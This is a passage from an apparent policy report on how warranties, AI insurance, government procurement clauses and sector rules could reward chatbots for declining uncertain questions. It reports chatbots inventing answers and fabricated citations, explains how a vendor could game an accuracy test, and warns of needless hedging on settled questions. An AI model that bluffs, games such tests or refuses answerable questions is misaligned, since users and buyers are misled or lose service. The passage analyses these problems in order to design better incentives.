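Digital Diagnostics, an American company, accepts more responsibility. Its AI system examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, and gives a result without a doctor's review. The company has said it accepts liability for the system's performance and carries malpractice insurance. This commitment is weaker than a warranty that pays for every miss, because a patient would still have to bring a claim.

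The system also abstains when the photographs aren't good enough, and the clinic can then take new ones or refer the patient to a specialist. In the trial that led to its approval in 2018, it gave a result for 96% of patients whose eyes could be assessed. It detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others. Like fraud screening, and unlike Drive Pilot, it handles most cases while its seller takes responsibility for errors.

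### How a chatbot could guarantee its answers

A vendor could borrow Stripe's approach and guarantee some answers but not others. When the vendor wouldn't guarantee an answer, the bank's staff would handle the question, or the bank could release the answer at its own risk.

Suppose the vendor charges $1 for each guaranteed answer and covers the bank's full loss of $40 for each error. It will guarantee an answer only if the risk of error is below 2.5%. Of the 100 questions in the earlier example, it would accept the 60 easiest, earning $60 in fees and paying out $48. It would decline the 20 questions on which it is 90% likely to be right, although the bank would rather have those answers than send the questions to staff. Full compensation at a low price makes the vendor too cautious, as it does in fraud screening.

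A higher fee solves this. A handoff costs the bank $6, so the bank could pay up to $6 for a guaranteed answer. At that price, the vendor accepts any question with a risk of error below 15%, which matches the bank's 85% threshold. The vendor answers 80 questions and declines the 20 hardest, and the contract doesn't need a minimum coverage rate or a fee for handoffs.

On those terms, however, the vendor keeps the whole benefit. It collects $480 and pays out $128, while the bank is no better off than if its staff had answered everything. The bank could ask for a fixed monthly rebate. This would give it part of the gain without changing which questions the vendor accepts. Competition between vendors should push the rebate up.

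The guarantee still depends on the bank finding the errors. If the bank detects only 30% of them, the vendor would have to pay about $133 for each error found to keep its threshold at 85%. A vendor might accept that more readily if the bank checked a random sample of answers, because the vendor could then estimate its losses in advance.

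## Insurance for AI errors

A vendor or a bank can buy insurance against the cost of a chatbot's errors. The insurer then has a reason to find out which systems make costly mistakes. If it charges careful customers less, a chatbot that says "I don't know" at the right times can reduce its owner's premium.

### How a premium could reward handoffs

Suppose the bank's chatbot receives 100,000 questions a year and answers 2,000 of them wrongly. One error in 1,000 leads to a $20,000 claim, perhaps from a customer who lost a house because a transfer arrived late. The insurer should expect two claims a year, costing $40,000. The bank then has the chatbot hand another 5,000 uncertain questions a year to staff, at $6 each, and wrong answers fall to 500. This reduces the expected cost of claims by $30,000, which is also what the handoffs cost.

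The average error costs the insurer $20. If the premium fully reflects this, a $6 handoff pays for itself when the risk of error is above 30%, which puts the confidence threshold at 70%. Insurers also charge more than expected claims. If the insurer adds 30%, each error raises the premium by $26 and the threshold rises to 77%. The bank then saves $39,000 in premiums by spending $30,000 on handoffs.

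An uninsured bank would avoid the same claims, but it would struggle to see the benefit. With two claims a year on average, about one year in seven would have none even if the chatbot guessed freely. An insurer can check the answers to 1,000 random questions instead of waiting for claims. It should find about 20 errors before the change and five after.

The insurer could also make human review a condition of cover, and refuse claims if the bank let the chatbot answer when its confidence was below an agreed level. This works only if the reviewers are good at finding errors. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that human capacity to check AI's work is scarce and will shrink as companies automate the junior jobs in which people learn to do it.

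Badly priced insurance makes guessing more attractive. If the premium stays the same no matter how often the chatbot guesses, the bank can save $30,000 by cancelling the extra handoffs and leave the insurer to pay the extra claims. Insurers usually limit this problem, known as moral hazard, with a deductible, the part of each claim that the customer pays. But with a $5,000 deductible, the average error would cost the bank only $5, less than a handoff costs.

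### What the products pay for

The German company Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, under a product now called aiSure. Its paper *Insuring Generative AI* explains how the company would cover hallucinations. The developer must limit the system to one defined task. The two sides then agree on what counts as a hallucination, how to test for it, and what level of performance is acceptable. Munich Re pays if the customer suffers damage and the system has performed worse than agreed.

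Tests of the model's robustness help set the premium. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that stable performance matters. It also says Munich Re can pay even if nobody is legally liable, so the cover can include a bank's own losses. If the developer of the underlying model changes it, Munich Re can pause the cover, adjust the threshold or charge more. This is sensible because hallucination rates have changed a lot between versions of the same model.

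Mosaic Insurance, a Bermudian company, offers up to €15 million of this cover. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* reports that the cover pays when a system misses an accuracy target the vendor guaranteed to its customer. Mosaic first asks for historical data comparing the model's predictions with what happened.

This kind of policy puts a price on errors, but whether it rewards abstention depends on the target. The table applies two targets to the 100 questions from the earlier example.

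| What the chatbot does | Right answers, as a share of all questions | Right answers, as a share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Answers all 100 | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| Hands off the 20 hardest | 76.8% | 96.0% |

If the vendor guarantees that 85% of all questions will get a right answer, the careful chatbot misses the target and the careless one meets it. If the vendor instead guarantees that 95% of the answers given will be right, the results are reversed. Mosaic gives the example of a tool that must identify at least 98% of fraudulent transactions. Such a tool would have to avoid declining difficult cases, unless the contract counted a referral to a person as a success.

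Armilla, a Canadian company, sells cover from insurers at Lloyd's of London. The policy pays legal costs and damages when someone sues a business over an AI failure. The failures covered include hallucinations and drift, a gradual decline in performance (Insurance Journal, 2025). But a single hallucination is not enough for a payout, because the insurer must judge that the system has performed worse than initially expected, according to *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a *Financial Times* article reprinted by Armilla. For example, the policy could pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%.

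A chatbot that had always bluffed at the same rate would therefore be performing as expected. Air Canada had to honour a discount that its chatbot had invented, and Armilla said its policy would have covered the loss only if the chatbot had been doing worse than expected. Armilla assesses each model before insuring it, and Chaucer, one of the insurers behind the policies, says it will reject systems that are too prone to breakdown. This may exclude the systems that bluff most, but a system that declines to answer more often won't necessarily get a lower premium.

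The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, links insurance more closely to testing. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) describes a policy for ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. The policy, backed by traditional insurers, covers financial losses from hallucinations and data leaks. AIUC also created AIUC-1, a safety standard with about 50 requirements. One of them, reproduced on myctrl.tools, requires outside experts to test for hallucinations at least every three months.

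Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC would base its prices on how safe a system proved in audits, so a lower hallucination rate should reduce the premium. No public schedule appears to show by how much. A test of hallucinations alone would not penalise a system for declining too many questions, but buyers can easily notice excessive refusals themselves.

AIUC has a potential conflict of interest, because it gains customers by certifying them. The Cloud Security Alliance says that AIUC helps companies fix gaps and runs the technical tests before the certification audit. Auditors who depend on their clients for fees are in a similar position. The insurers who back the policies have a reason to object to tests that are too lenient, because they pay the claims.

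In comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, AIUC also proposed classifying AI incidents by how the system failed. One category, "inadequate escalation", could include a chatbot answering a question it should have handed to a person. With enough such records, insurers could estimate how much they save when a system hands questions to people more often.

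Testudo, another specialist, covers claims by third parties, according to agentinsured-eu.pages.dev, a guide to the AI insurance market. With cover like this or Armilla's, the insurer pays for an error only if someone discovers it and makes a claim.

### Exclusions and silent cover

Most businesses that use AI already have general insurance. In the United States, a general liability policy typically covers injuries, property damage and some other harms, such as defamation. Errors and omissions (E&O) policies cover financial losses from faulty professional services. Many of these policies were written before chatbots were common, so it is often unclear whether they cover AI errors, a situation the industry calls "silent" cover.

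Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to their general liability policies. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes the three exclusions offered by Verisk, the company that publishes the standard wording.

| Exclusion | Harms from generative AI that it removes from cover |
|---|---|
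| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in the cover for products and completed work |

These exclusions matter for a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice or falsely accuses someone of a crime, since personal and advertising injury includes defamation. They matter much less for the bank's chatbot, because a wrong transfer fee causes a purely financial loss, which general liability policies usually don't cover anyway. An exclusion in the bank's E&O policy would matter more.

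Insurers can choose whether to use the exclusions. In August 2026, Jergler quoted Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer who had seen more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use them and expected adoption to follow soon. By November, Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that AI exclusions were spreading through both general liability and E&O policies.

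But in September, Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers had not addressed AI in their policies and that the market had no clear standard. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* found that some British insurers were beginning to promise AI cover explicitly, while American ones concentrated on exclusions. Even explicit cover can be small. A broker told the *Financial Times* that a general policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $25,000 for AI-related liabilities.

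Silent cover gives the bank little reason to reduce errors, because its premium doesn't depend on how often the chatbot guesses. An exclusion makes the bank pay for the errors itself, which should encourage caution. This incentive is weaker for a small company that one large claim would bankrupt. An exclusion also removes the insurer's reason to test the chatbot. Allen (2026) worries in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that companies without cover will use less AI, and proposes four policies to build an insurance market.

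### What the claims record shows

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but the record for AI contains few wrong answers by chatbots. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Deepfakes and copyright disputes were prominent, while the businesses that deploy AI barely appeared. Making models better at saying "I don't know" would prevent few of those losses, because a person who makes a deepfake wants the false output, and an accurate answer can still infringe copyright.

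Wrong answers may do harm that the record doesn't show. The bank's customers might never notice an error, or might accept a $40 refund, which is far too small for an insurance claim. Either way, the insurer has no loss to price. If only one error in 10,000 led to a $20,000 claim, the average error would cost the insurer $2, and even an accurate premium would not justify a $6 handoff.

### Pricing each task

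An insurer with no past claims could try to estimate losses by examining what an AI system does. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this for AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. The method combines a log of the agent's actions with information about the customer, because a mistake that is harmless in a test database may be ruinous in a bank's accounts.

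It scores each action for how hard it is to reverse, how much it could affect, how uncertain the agent is, when it happens, and how easily someone could prove that the agent caused a loss:

risk of an action = irreversibility × weighted sum of the other four scores

Reading a file has an irreversibility of 0, so it adds no risk. Sending a message to an outsider scores 0.8 and permanently deleting data scores 1. The method combines the risk of the average action with that of the riskiest ones and converts the result into a probability of loss. It then uses the likely damage, the strength of the evidence, and the policy's deductible and limit to estimate the insurer's expected payment.

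In one example, an agent repairs some code and then changes a company's live database without a trial run. The estimated probability of loss rises from 6% to 23% at that step, and ends at 22%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453 and the premium is $12,324, which includes a large surcharge for the chance of an unusually bad outcome. A person should review an action if the expected reduction in claims exceeds the cost of the review. Xu and colleagues put that cost at $80 for a software company, so checking the database change would save money even if it prevented only 2% of the expected loss.

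They tested the prices on 25,000 simulated tasks, divided among customers with different amounts at risk. A single price for everyone using the same AI product differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task, while prices based on the logs and the customer differed by $569. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task. In the simulation, this led to adverse selection, as in the market for used cars, with low-risk customers gradually leaving and the price rising for everyone else.

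Better prices did not make the agents safer, so the researchers also tested reviews, using logs of 1,000 real coding tasks.

| Rule for reviewing tasks | Share reviewed | Average loss in the worst 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Review any dangerous type of action | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| Review when a panel of AI models advises it | 51.3% | about $3,100 |
| Review when the expected saving exceeds the cost | 18.8% | $3,069 |

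The last rule cut the worst losses by 72% compared with no reviews. This supports the idea that selective handoffs can be worth more than frequent ones, but the dollar figures came from the researchers' own rules, not insurance claims. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which makes those rules plausible but doesn't show that the amounts are right. The simulation also generated its logs from the true risk of failure, so the logs were bound to be informative. On 5,000 real coding tasks, the risk score ranked a more dangerous task above a safer one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

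The test on real logs also left out the uncertainty score, which is the one most relevant to abstention. Xu and colleagues suggest measuring uncertainty by running the agent several times and checking whether it chooses the same actions, much like Kalai and colleagues' consistency check, but the real logs recorded only one run per task. The results therefore support reviewing actions that are hard to undo, but provide little evidence about the value of reviewing actions the agent is unsure of.

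### Can insurers act as regulators?

In 2012, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers can reduce carelessness by choosing whom to cover, charging more for risk and advising customers on avoiding losses. They suggested that governments could usefully leave some regulation to insurers. AIUC's founder, Rune Kvist, makes a similar case for AI. He says in Orrick's *Who Is Accountable for AI?* (2025) that insurers were often behind the most effective past standards. Fortune gives the example of car crash tests.

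Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that insurers do much less to change their customers' behavior than the theory suggests, because they often lack the information or the incentive. Raising the price, lowering the limit or excluding the risk is usually easier. An insurer that spent heavily to learn which chatbot handoffs prevent claims would also have trouble keeping the benefit, since its rivals could copy the rules.

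Cyber insurance is probably the closest precedent, and its record is mixed. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues examined US insurers' regulatory filings in 2019 and found that some had set early prices by guesswork or by copying competitors. Insurers mostly learned about a customer's security from questionnaires. When ransomware attacks became much more costly around 2020, insurers raised prices sharply, and many began to demand multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

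Insurers can evidently impose a precaution once its absence has cost them enough money, but wrong answers from chatbots don't seem to have cost them that much yet. Enforcing a precaution is difficult if the insurer relies on the customer's word. In 2022, the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a cyber policy, alleging that the customer had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication. An insurer that required human review of uncertain answers would need access to the chatbot's logs to avoid similar disputes.

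Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, shows why that access matters to buyers too. In this model, a professional firm uses AI and promises to compensate clients if its staff fail to catch the AI's errors. Like a warranty, a large enough promise can distinguish firms with skilled staff from the rest. But if an insurer covers the promise without checking the staff, careless firms can afford to make it too. The range of client stakes over which a promise can tell the two apart depends on

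firm's own capital + chance that an audit reveals its skill × insurer's capital

where the second term is slightly larger if the insurer charges more than expected claims. With $1 million of its own and $10 million from an insurer that never looks, the firm's promise is as informative as one backed by $1 million. If the audit reveals its skill half the time, the figure is $6 million. A buyer should therefore ask what an insurer tested, and not only how much it would pay. The same reasoning applies to a vendor whose chatbot declines at the right times.

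Even a well-informed insurer has to worry about errors that many customers share. Data Science Conversations, a podcast on Munich Re's AI cover, mentions this risk for clients that use similar underlying models. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 banks whose chatbots all use the same model. Each bank normally has $40,000 of claims a year, but there is a 2% chance that a bad update raises this to $1 million for all of them. Premiums equal to expected claims would bring in about $59 million a year, but a bad year would cost $1 billion. Insuring 10,000 banks would multiply both figures by ten, so selling more policies wouldn't solve the problem. Xu and colleagues conclude that insurers would need payment limits, exclusions, reinsurance or government support for such losses.

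Abstention helps with a shared error only if the model has low confidence in its answer. If an update makes every chatbot confidently wrong about the same fee, none of them will hand the question to staff. An insurer could limit the loss by requiring staff to check a random 1% of answers as they go out. If 10,000 customers asked about that fee, staff would on average find the error after about 100 wrong answers. At $40 per wrong answer, the bank would lose about $4,000 instead of $400,000. Checking 1,000 of its 100,000 answers a year would cost $6,000 if a check took as long as a handoff.

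## What procurement terms can require

A buyer can require random checks or human review in the purchase contract, even if no insurer insists on them. The US federal government has gone further. Since 2025, its policy has been to buy only language models that admit uncertainty, but it has never limited how often they may guess.

### The American rule

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order meant mainly to keep agencies from buying models that the administration considered politically biased. The order allows agencies to buy only models developed under two principles, "ideological neutrality" and "truth-seeking". The second requires models to be truthful and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

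Read literally, this requirement applies when the available evidence is incomplete or contradictory, but not when the model simply doesn't know the answer. If historians disagree about how many people died in a battle, the model must acknowledge the uncertainty. But reliable information about what PGGB stands for is complete and consistent, so a model that invents an answer breaks only the general duty to be truthful.

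The order told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies spend money, to write the details while avoiding "over-prescription". In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, OMB's director, Vought (2025), listed four things agencies must request from every vendor: an acceptable use policy; a document summarising the model's training, risks and test scores; guidance for users; and a way for users to report bad outputs. Vendors don't have to show in any of these how often the model guesses.

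Agencies may also ask for the items on Vought's optional list, which include the instructions that govern how a model responds when reliable information is incomplete, and its scores for honesty or accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions. Those would help a buyer, but the memorandum doesn't specify a test or a passing score. An agency can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation, and the order makes the vendor pay the cost of removing the system. A vendor therefore pays no penalty if it bluffs and then fixes the problem when an agency complains.

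Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that vendors evaluate themselves, often on benchmarks they can game, and that users' complaints mostly go to the vendor. An earlier OMB memorandum requires independent evaluation of AI systems. The new memorandum doesn't repeat that requirement, but it may still apply, since Vought described the new memorandum as complementing the earlier one. Hickok also doubts that a language model has any way to determine what is factual. That seems too strong, since models have some usable information about their own uncertainty, but the doubt is a good reason to measure how a model behaves instead of accepting a vendor's description.

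The requirements largely did not apply to existing contracts, which agencies had to change only "to the extent practicable". Hickok points out that xAI was selling its Grok model to the government for 42 cents per agency under an 18-month contract. At that price, an agency that cut the fee to penalize the vendor when its model presented guesses as fact would save almost nothing.

### From "ensure" to "reasonable efforts"

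The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, spent much of 2026 turning the principles into a standard clause. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the March version required vendors only to make "commercial efforts to ensure" that their systems followed the principles, while the June version required them to ensure it.

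Vendors objected, and the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, wanted the duty limited to commercially reasonable efforts. It largely got its way. The final clause, quoted by Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, requires the vendor to use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to answer factual questions and prioritise accuracy. The sentence continues "and must acknowledge uncertainty", which could be read as a stricter duty without the qualifier, though a vendor would surely argue that "reasonable efforts" covers both.

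The government may run automated tests of a model's truthfulness and suspend its use at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor dealt with the problem, so not every change favored the vendors. Vendors must also report, within seven days, any material change that makes outputs less truthful. If the government terminates a contract for cause, the vendor's liability for removing the system is capped at 25% of the order, which would be about 10 cents on an order worth 42 cents. Suspension is a more serious threat, particularly to a vendor that sold cheaply in the hope of later business.

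GSA's AI contract clause overrides any conflicting vendor terms, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. This could weaken a standard disclaimer of accuracy, but a vendor that has promised only reasonable efforts can keep that promise even if its AI gives a wrong answer.

The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, as a temporary departure from GSA's regulations, pending formal rulemaking. The next day the Pentagon issued templates for its own contracts. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that the templates include standard language for solicitations and contracts, which each part of the department can adapt to the risk of its purchase. By late 2026, a vendor selling to the US government generally had to promise some candour about uncertainty, but OMB and GSA had not set a numerical standard for it or a financial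 penalty for each failure.

Critics worry about the politics attached to that promise. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology calls the final text a better balance but warns that an official could still use it to coerce a vendor (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objects to the government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase open to very different readings. A nervous vendor might respond by making its model hedge on politically sensitive questions that have well-established answers. Such hedging would be closer to a policy refusal than to abstention, and it would make the model less truthful.

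Agencies also need someone to take over when a model declines. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the Agriculture Department, as saying "we just don't have the resources anymore" to keep a person involved in AI tasks. Rojas was talking mostly about securing AI agents, and an official from another agency favoured keeping people involved. But an agency gains less from abstention if it has no staff to take the question. In the bank example, losing the staff lowered the confidence threshold for answering from 85% to 75%, so a system that is 60% sure should still decline.

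### Clauses in Europe and Australia

The European Union's model contractual clauses for AI, updated in March 2025, come closer to requiring a measurement. Public buyers can choose a full version for high-risk systems or a lighter one for others. The supplier must provide an appropriate level of accuracy, and the parties can specify the levels and metrics in an annex. Other clauses cover human oversight, record-keeping and the buyer's right to an audit.

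A city could use the annex to set separate limits for wrong answers and declined questions. It could also set a single target, such as "95% accuracy", which would reward guessing. The clauses are voluntary and leave acceptance, payment and liability to the rest of the contract, so the buyer still has to decide what happens when a system misses its target.

Australia's model clauses, from its Digital Transformation Agency, cover suppliers that use AI to do a job as well as those that sell AI systems. Broadly, a supplier has to tell the buying agency about its use of AI, get approval, keep records and remain responsible for the work. For AI systems, the clauses also cover testing, monitoring and human oversight. They don't set a standard payment for errors.

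### The Deloitte refund

In 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations showed that a buyer can use an ordinary services contract to penalise a supplier for presenting invented material as fact. The department had hired the consultancy Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review a system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the department published the report, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. One was a book attributed to a colleague of his, on a subject outside her field. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

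In October 2025, the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee, nearly A$98,000, or about 22% of the total. The department said the report's recommendations hadn't changed.

The buyer did not need to prove that a machine had made the errors, because an invented source is defective work whoever invents it. Deloitte would probably have kept the whole fee if the writers had admitted in the report that they could find no source for a point.

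The penalty, however, depended on a reader happening to know that the book was implausible. If consultants expected someone to catch such errors in one in ten affected reports, a refund of this size would cost them less than A$10,000 per affected report on average. The bad publicity may have been a stronger deterrent.

The following month, the Australian government published an AI plan for its public service that set out expectations for consultants, who remain responsible for work they produce with AI. That responsibility makes it harder for consultants to blame the tool for errors, but it does not ensure that anyone checks the footnotes.

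### Writing a clause that measures guessing

A buyer who wants more than a promise of effort needs a test. The bank could pick 500 past customer questions at random and have staff establish the right answers. It should add about 60 unanswerable questions, such as questions about fees that have been deleted from a test copy of its documents, and count any answer to those as an error.

The bank should publish its scoring rule in the invitation to bid. Given the bank's costs, a right answer is worth $6 more than a handoff, and a wrong answer is worth $34 less. If a right answer scores one point and a handoff scores zero, a wrong answer should lose 5.67 points. Per 100 ordinary questions, the careful chatbot from the earlier example scores 58.7 points and the one that answers everything scores 25.3. Each point is worth $6 to the bank, so it can multiply the difference in scores by $6 and compare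 the result with the difference in price.

Most contracts also need a maximum selective error rate and a minimum coverage, which are simple limits that both sides can enforce. The bank should calculate coverage from the ordinary questions only, because counting the planted ones would penalise a system for correctly declining to answer them.

A lower ceiling on the error rate takes a larger test to verify. If a system's true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in n answers would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n reaches 299. A clean run of about 300 answers therefore supports a rate below 1% at 95% confidence. Declined questions don't count toward that total, so a system that answers only 60% of questions must be asked about 500.

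| Ceiling on selective error rate | Answers needed, with none wrong | Questions needed at 60% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 60 | about 100 |
| 1% | about 300 | about 500 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 5,000 |

These are minimum sizes, and tests this small would often fail good vendors. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the 1% ceiling, would give 300 answers without an error only 22% of the time. Even at 0.1%, it would fail about one test in four. A fairer test would use 3,000 answers and allow up to 20 errors, which a system with a 0.5% error rate would pass about 92% of the time. If the system answers 60% of the questions it is asked, that test needs 5,000 questions.

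The bank can use a much looser ceiling. Its careful chatbot answers 80% of questions and gets 4% of those answers wrong, while the careless one gets 11.2% wrong. A ceiling of 8% separates them, and 500 ordinary questions are enough to test for it. A system that answers 400 of them passes with up to 22 errors, since that result supports an error rate below 8% at 95% confidence. The careful chatbot would pass about 94% of the time and the careless one almost never. If each question costs $6 to prepare and grade, the same as a handoff, the test costs $3,000.

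The bank also needs to check the chatbot after installing it. Staff could review 300 random conversations a month, including handoffs, to see whether the chatbot declined questions it could have answered. The bank could reduce that month's fee if more than 8% of the answers in the sample are wrong. The careless chatbot would exceed that limit in about 95% of months, and the careful one would almost never exceed it by chance.

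Because detection is so likely, the fee reduction can be modest. Suppose the bank receives 10,000 questions a month and pays $1 per answer. The careless chatbot earns its vendor $10,000, and the careful one earns $8,000. With a 20% fee cut, the careless chatbot would still earn slightly more, at $8,100 on average. With a 25% cut, it would earn $7,625 on average, so the vendor would do better with the careful one.

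That cut would not compensate the bank for the $20,000 a month it loses by using the careless chatbot instead of the careful one. A vendor could also become less accurate and usually avoid the cut. If its error rate rose to 7%, it would exceed the limit in only about a quarter of months. The bank could make the cut grow with each extra error and reserve the right to end the contract after repeated failures.

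### How a vendor could game the test

The simplest trick is to add easy questions. The careless chatbot makes about 11 errors in 100 questions. If the test also contains 100 questions about opening hours and the chatbot answers them all correctly, its error rate falls to 5.6%, well under the ceiling. The bank should choose the questions itself and report results separately for fees, complaints and other important subjects. It should also exclude greetings and thanks from the monthly sample.

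A vendor could also train its system to be vague. "Fees may apply depending on the destination" is true, but it doesn't tell the customer what the transfer will cost. The clause could count any reply that omits the requested fact as declined, which lowers coverage. A wrong figure followed by "please check with your branch" should count as wrong. Otherwise the vendor could keep any answer from being counted as wrong by adding that phrase to all of them.

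If the vendor has seen the questions, it can tune the system to them. GSA's June draft let the government keep its benchmarks secret, and Pullin and colleagues note that the government had to reveal them only when it cited bias as the reason for acting against a vendor. The bank could also keep its questions secret, but a vendor that loses part of its fee will reasonably want to see the errors. The bank would have to replace any question it reveals.

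The contract also needs to limit retakes. A system whose true error rate is exactly at the ceiling has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. At 5%, a vendor that can retake the test with fresh questions has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

### When the model changes

GSA's seven-day notice covers changes that reduce truthfulness, but the vendor may not know an update has done this unless it tests for it. The June draft also required 30 days' notice of planned material changes. According to the law firm PilieroMazza, it also required vendors to use reasonable efforts to let the government use old and new models side by side for 30 days after a major update and 15 days after a minor one.

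During such an overlap, the bank could put its test questions to both versions. The old grades would still apply where the answers matched, so staff would grade only the answers that differed. The new version should replace the old one only after it passes. If the vendor withdraws the old version sooner, the contract could require the vendor to pay for staff to handle the affected questions.

Many vendors do not control the model they sell. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that the software company Palantir called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for how another firm's model functions. This objection is fair against a requirement to design and train a model in a certain way, but weaker against a limit on wrong answers, because a reseller can still measure confidence, withhold doubtful answers or switch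 to another model.

### Buyers with less power than a government

Even the US government struggled to impose its terms. Will reports that companies warned they might sell to agencies outside GSA, which would have left GSA with fewer suppliers. The final clause no longer required vendors to "ensure" compliance. A small firm buying AI has much less bargaining power than the government.

Testing also costs small buyers more relative to what they gain. A firm with the bank's costs but only 1,000 questions a month would gain $2,000 a month from having the careful chatbot, and auditing 300 conversations each month would cost $1,800. The firm could spread the same audit over three months and pay $600 a month, though a bad update might then go unnoticed for longer.

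Small buyers can share the work. Agencies that buy through GSA get its clause without negotiating it themselves, and the EU's model clauses grew out of ones the city of Amsterdam developed for its own purchases. Ten small credit unions could pay for one set of secret test questions and publish which chatbots passed, although each would still have to check that its own documents were up to date.

A firm that can't change the vendor's contract can still run part of the test before signing. Sixty unanswerable questions would cost about $360 at the bank's rate. If the chatbot declines all of them, the firm can be 95% confident that the chatbot answers fewer than 5% of such questions. If it answers 20, the firm can look for another vendor, or at least sign for only a month at a time.

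## Sector rules and liability law

The law gives some protection even to a firm too small to negotiate with a vendor, because the same rules apply to every vendor in the market. A government can test a system before it goes on sale, make someone pay damages when a wrong answer does harm, or forbid AI to answer certain questions. Any of these can discourage guessing. But a company can stop its system from guessing by having it decline either when it is unsure or whenever certain subjects come up, and lawmakers have seldom distinguished between the two.

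### An eye test that can return no result

The American company Digital Diagnostics accepts liability for its diabetic eye test, LumineticsCore. The test, formerly called IDx-DR, was the first medical AI that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to make a diagnosis without a doctor's review.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind that decision. It enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care clinics, where staff with four hours of training took the photographs. The system's sensitivity (the share of cases detected) was 87.2%, above the target of 85%, and its specificity (the share of other patients cleared) was 90.7%, above the target of 82.5%. It gave a usable result for 96.1% of patients.

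The system checks the quality of the photographs before it attempts a diagnosis. If they are too poor, the operator retakes them, with up to three attempts in all. If those fail, the operator widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and has up to three more attempts. The system reports that the images are of insufficient quality only after the sixth attempt fails. About 65% of participants needed only one attempt, and 24% needed the drops.

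That happened to 33 people, and ten of them had the disease, so declining is safe only if the clinic acts on it. If clinics sent all 33 home, the test would find 173 of the 208 people with the disease, or 83%. If clinics referred all 33 to a specialist, 183 of the 208 would see one, or 88%, but 23 people would be referred unnecessarily.

This kind of approval can reward a system for declining when it should. The trial counted missing results as well as errors, so the company could not hide how often the system declined to assess difficult eyes. An outside firm also locked the system beforehand, so the company could not change how readily it declined after seeing the results.

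Since 2021, American clinics have had a billing code for an autonomous analysis of retinal images and a report, but the code's wording doesn't settle whether a result of "insufficient quality" counts as a report. If an insurer decides that it doesn't, the clinic earns nothing from the patients who took the most work. It then has a reason to avoid people with cataracts, who needed more attempts in the trial.

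The company decides how cautious the system is and, because it accepts liability, also pays for what the system misses. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a review of the field, calls this arrangement "innovative but exceptional".

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah let an AI system called Doctronic start renewing prescriptions under a temporary waiver of state rules. The system can renew about 190 common drugs that a doctor has already prescribed. It confirms the patient's identity, checks a pharmacy database, asks about symptoms and other medicines, and either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

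Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists the reasons for a handoff, including conflicting information, a case outside the clinical guidelines, and signs of a complication from the drug. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. For the first 250 patients, a doctor must review every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.

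The agreement requires monthly figures on how often doctors agree with the system's approvals and, separately, with its denials. This is unusual, since most of the contracts and scores discussed so far leave out whether the system was right to decline. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the results for the first five months, and the table below is calculated from them.

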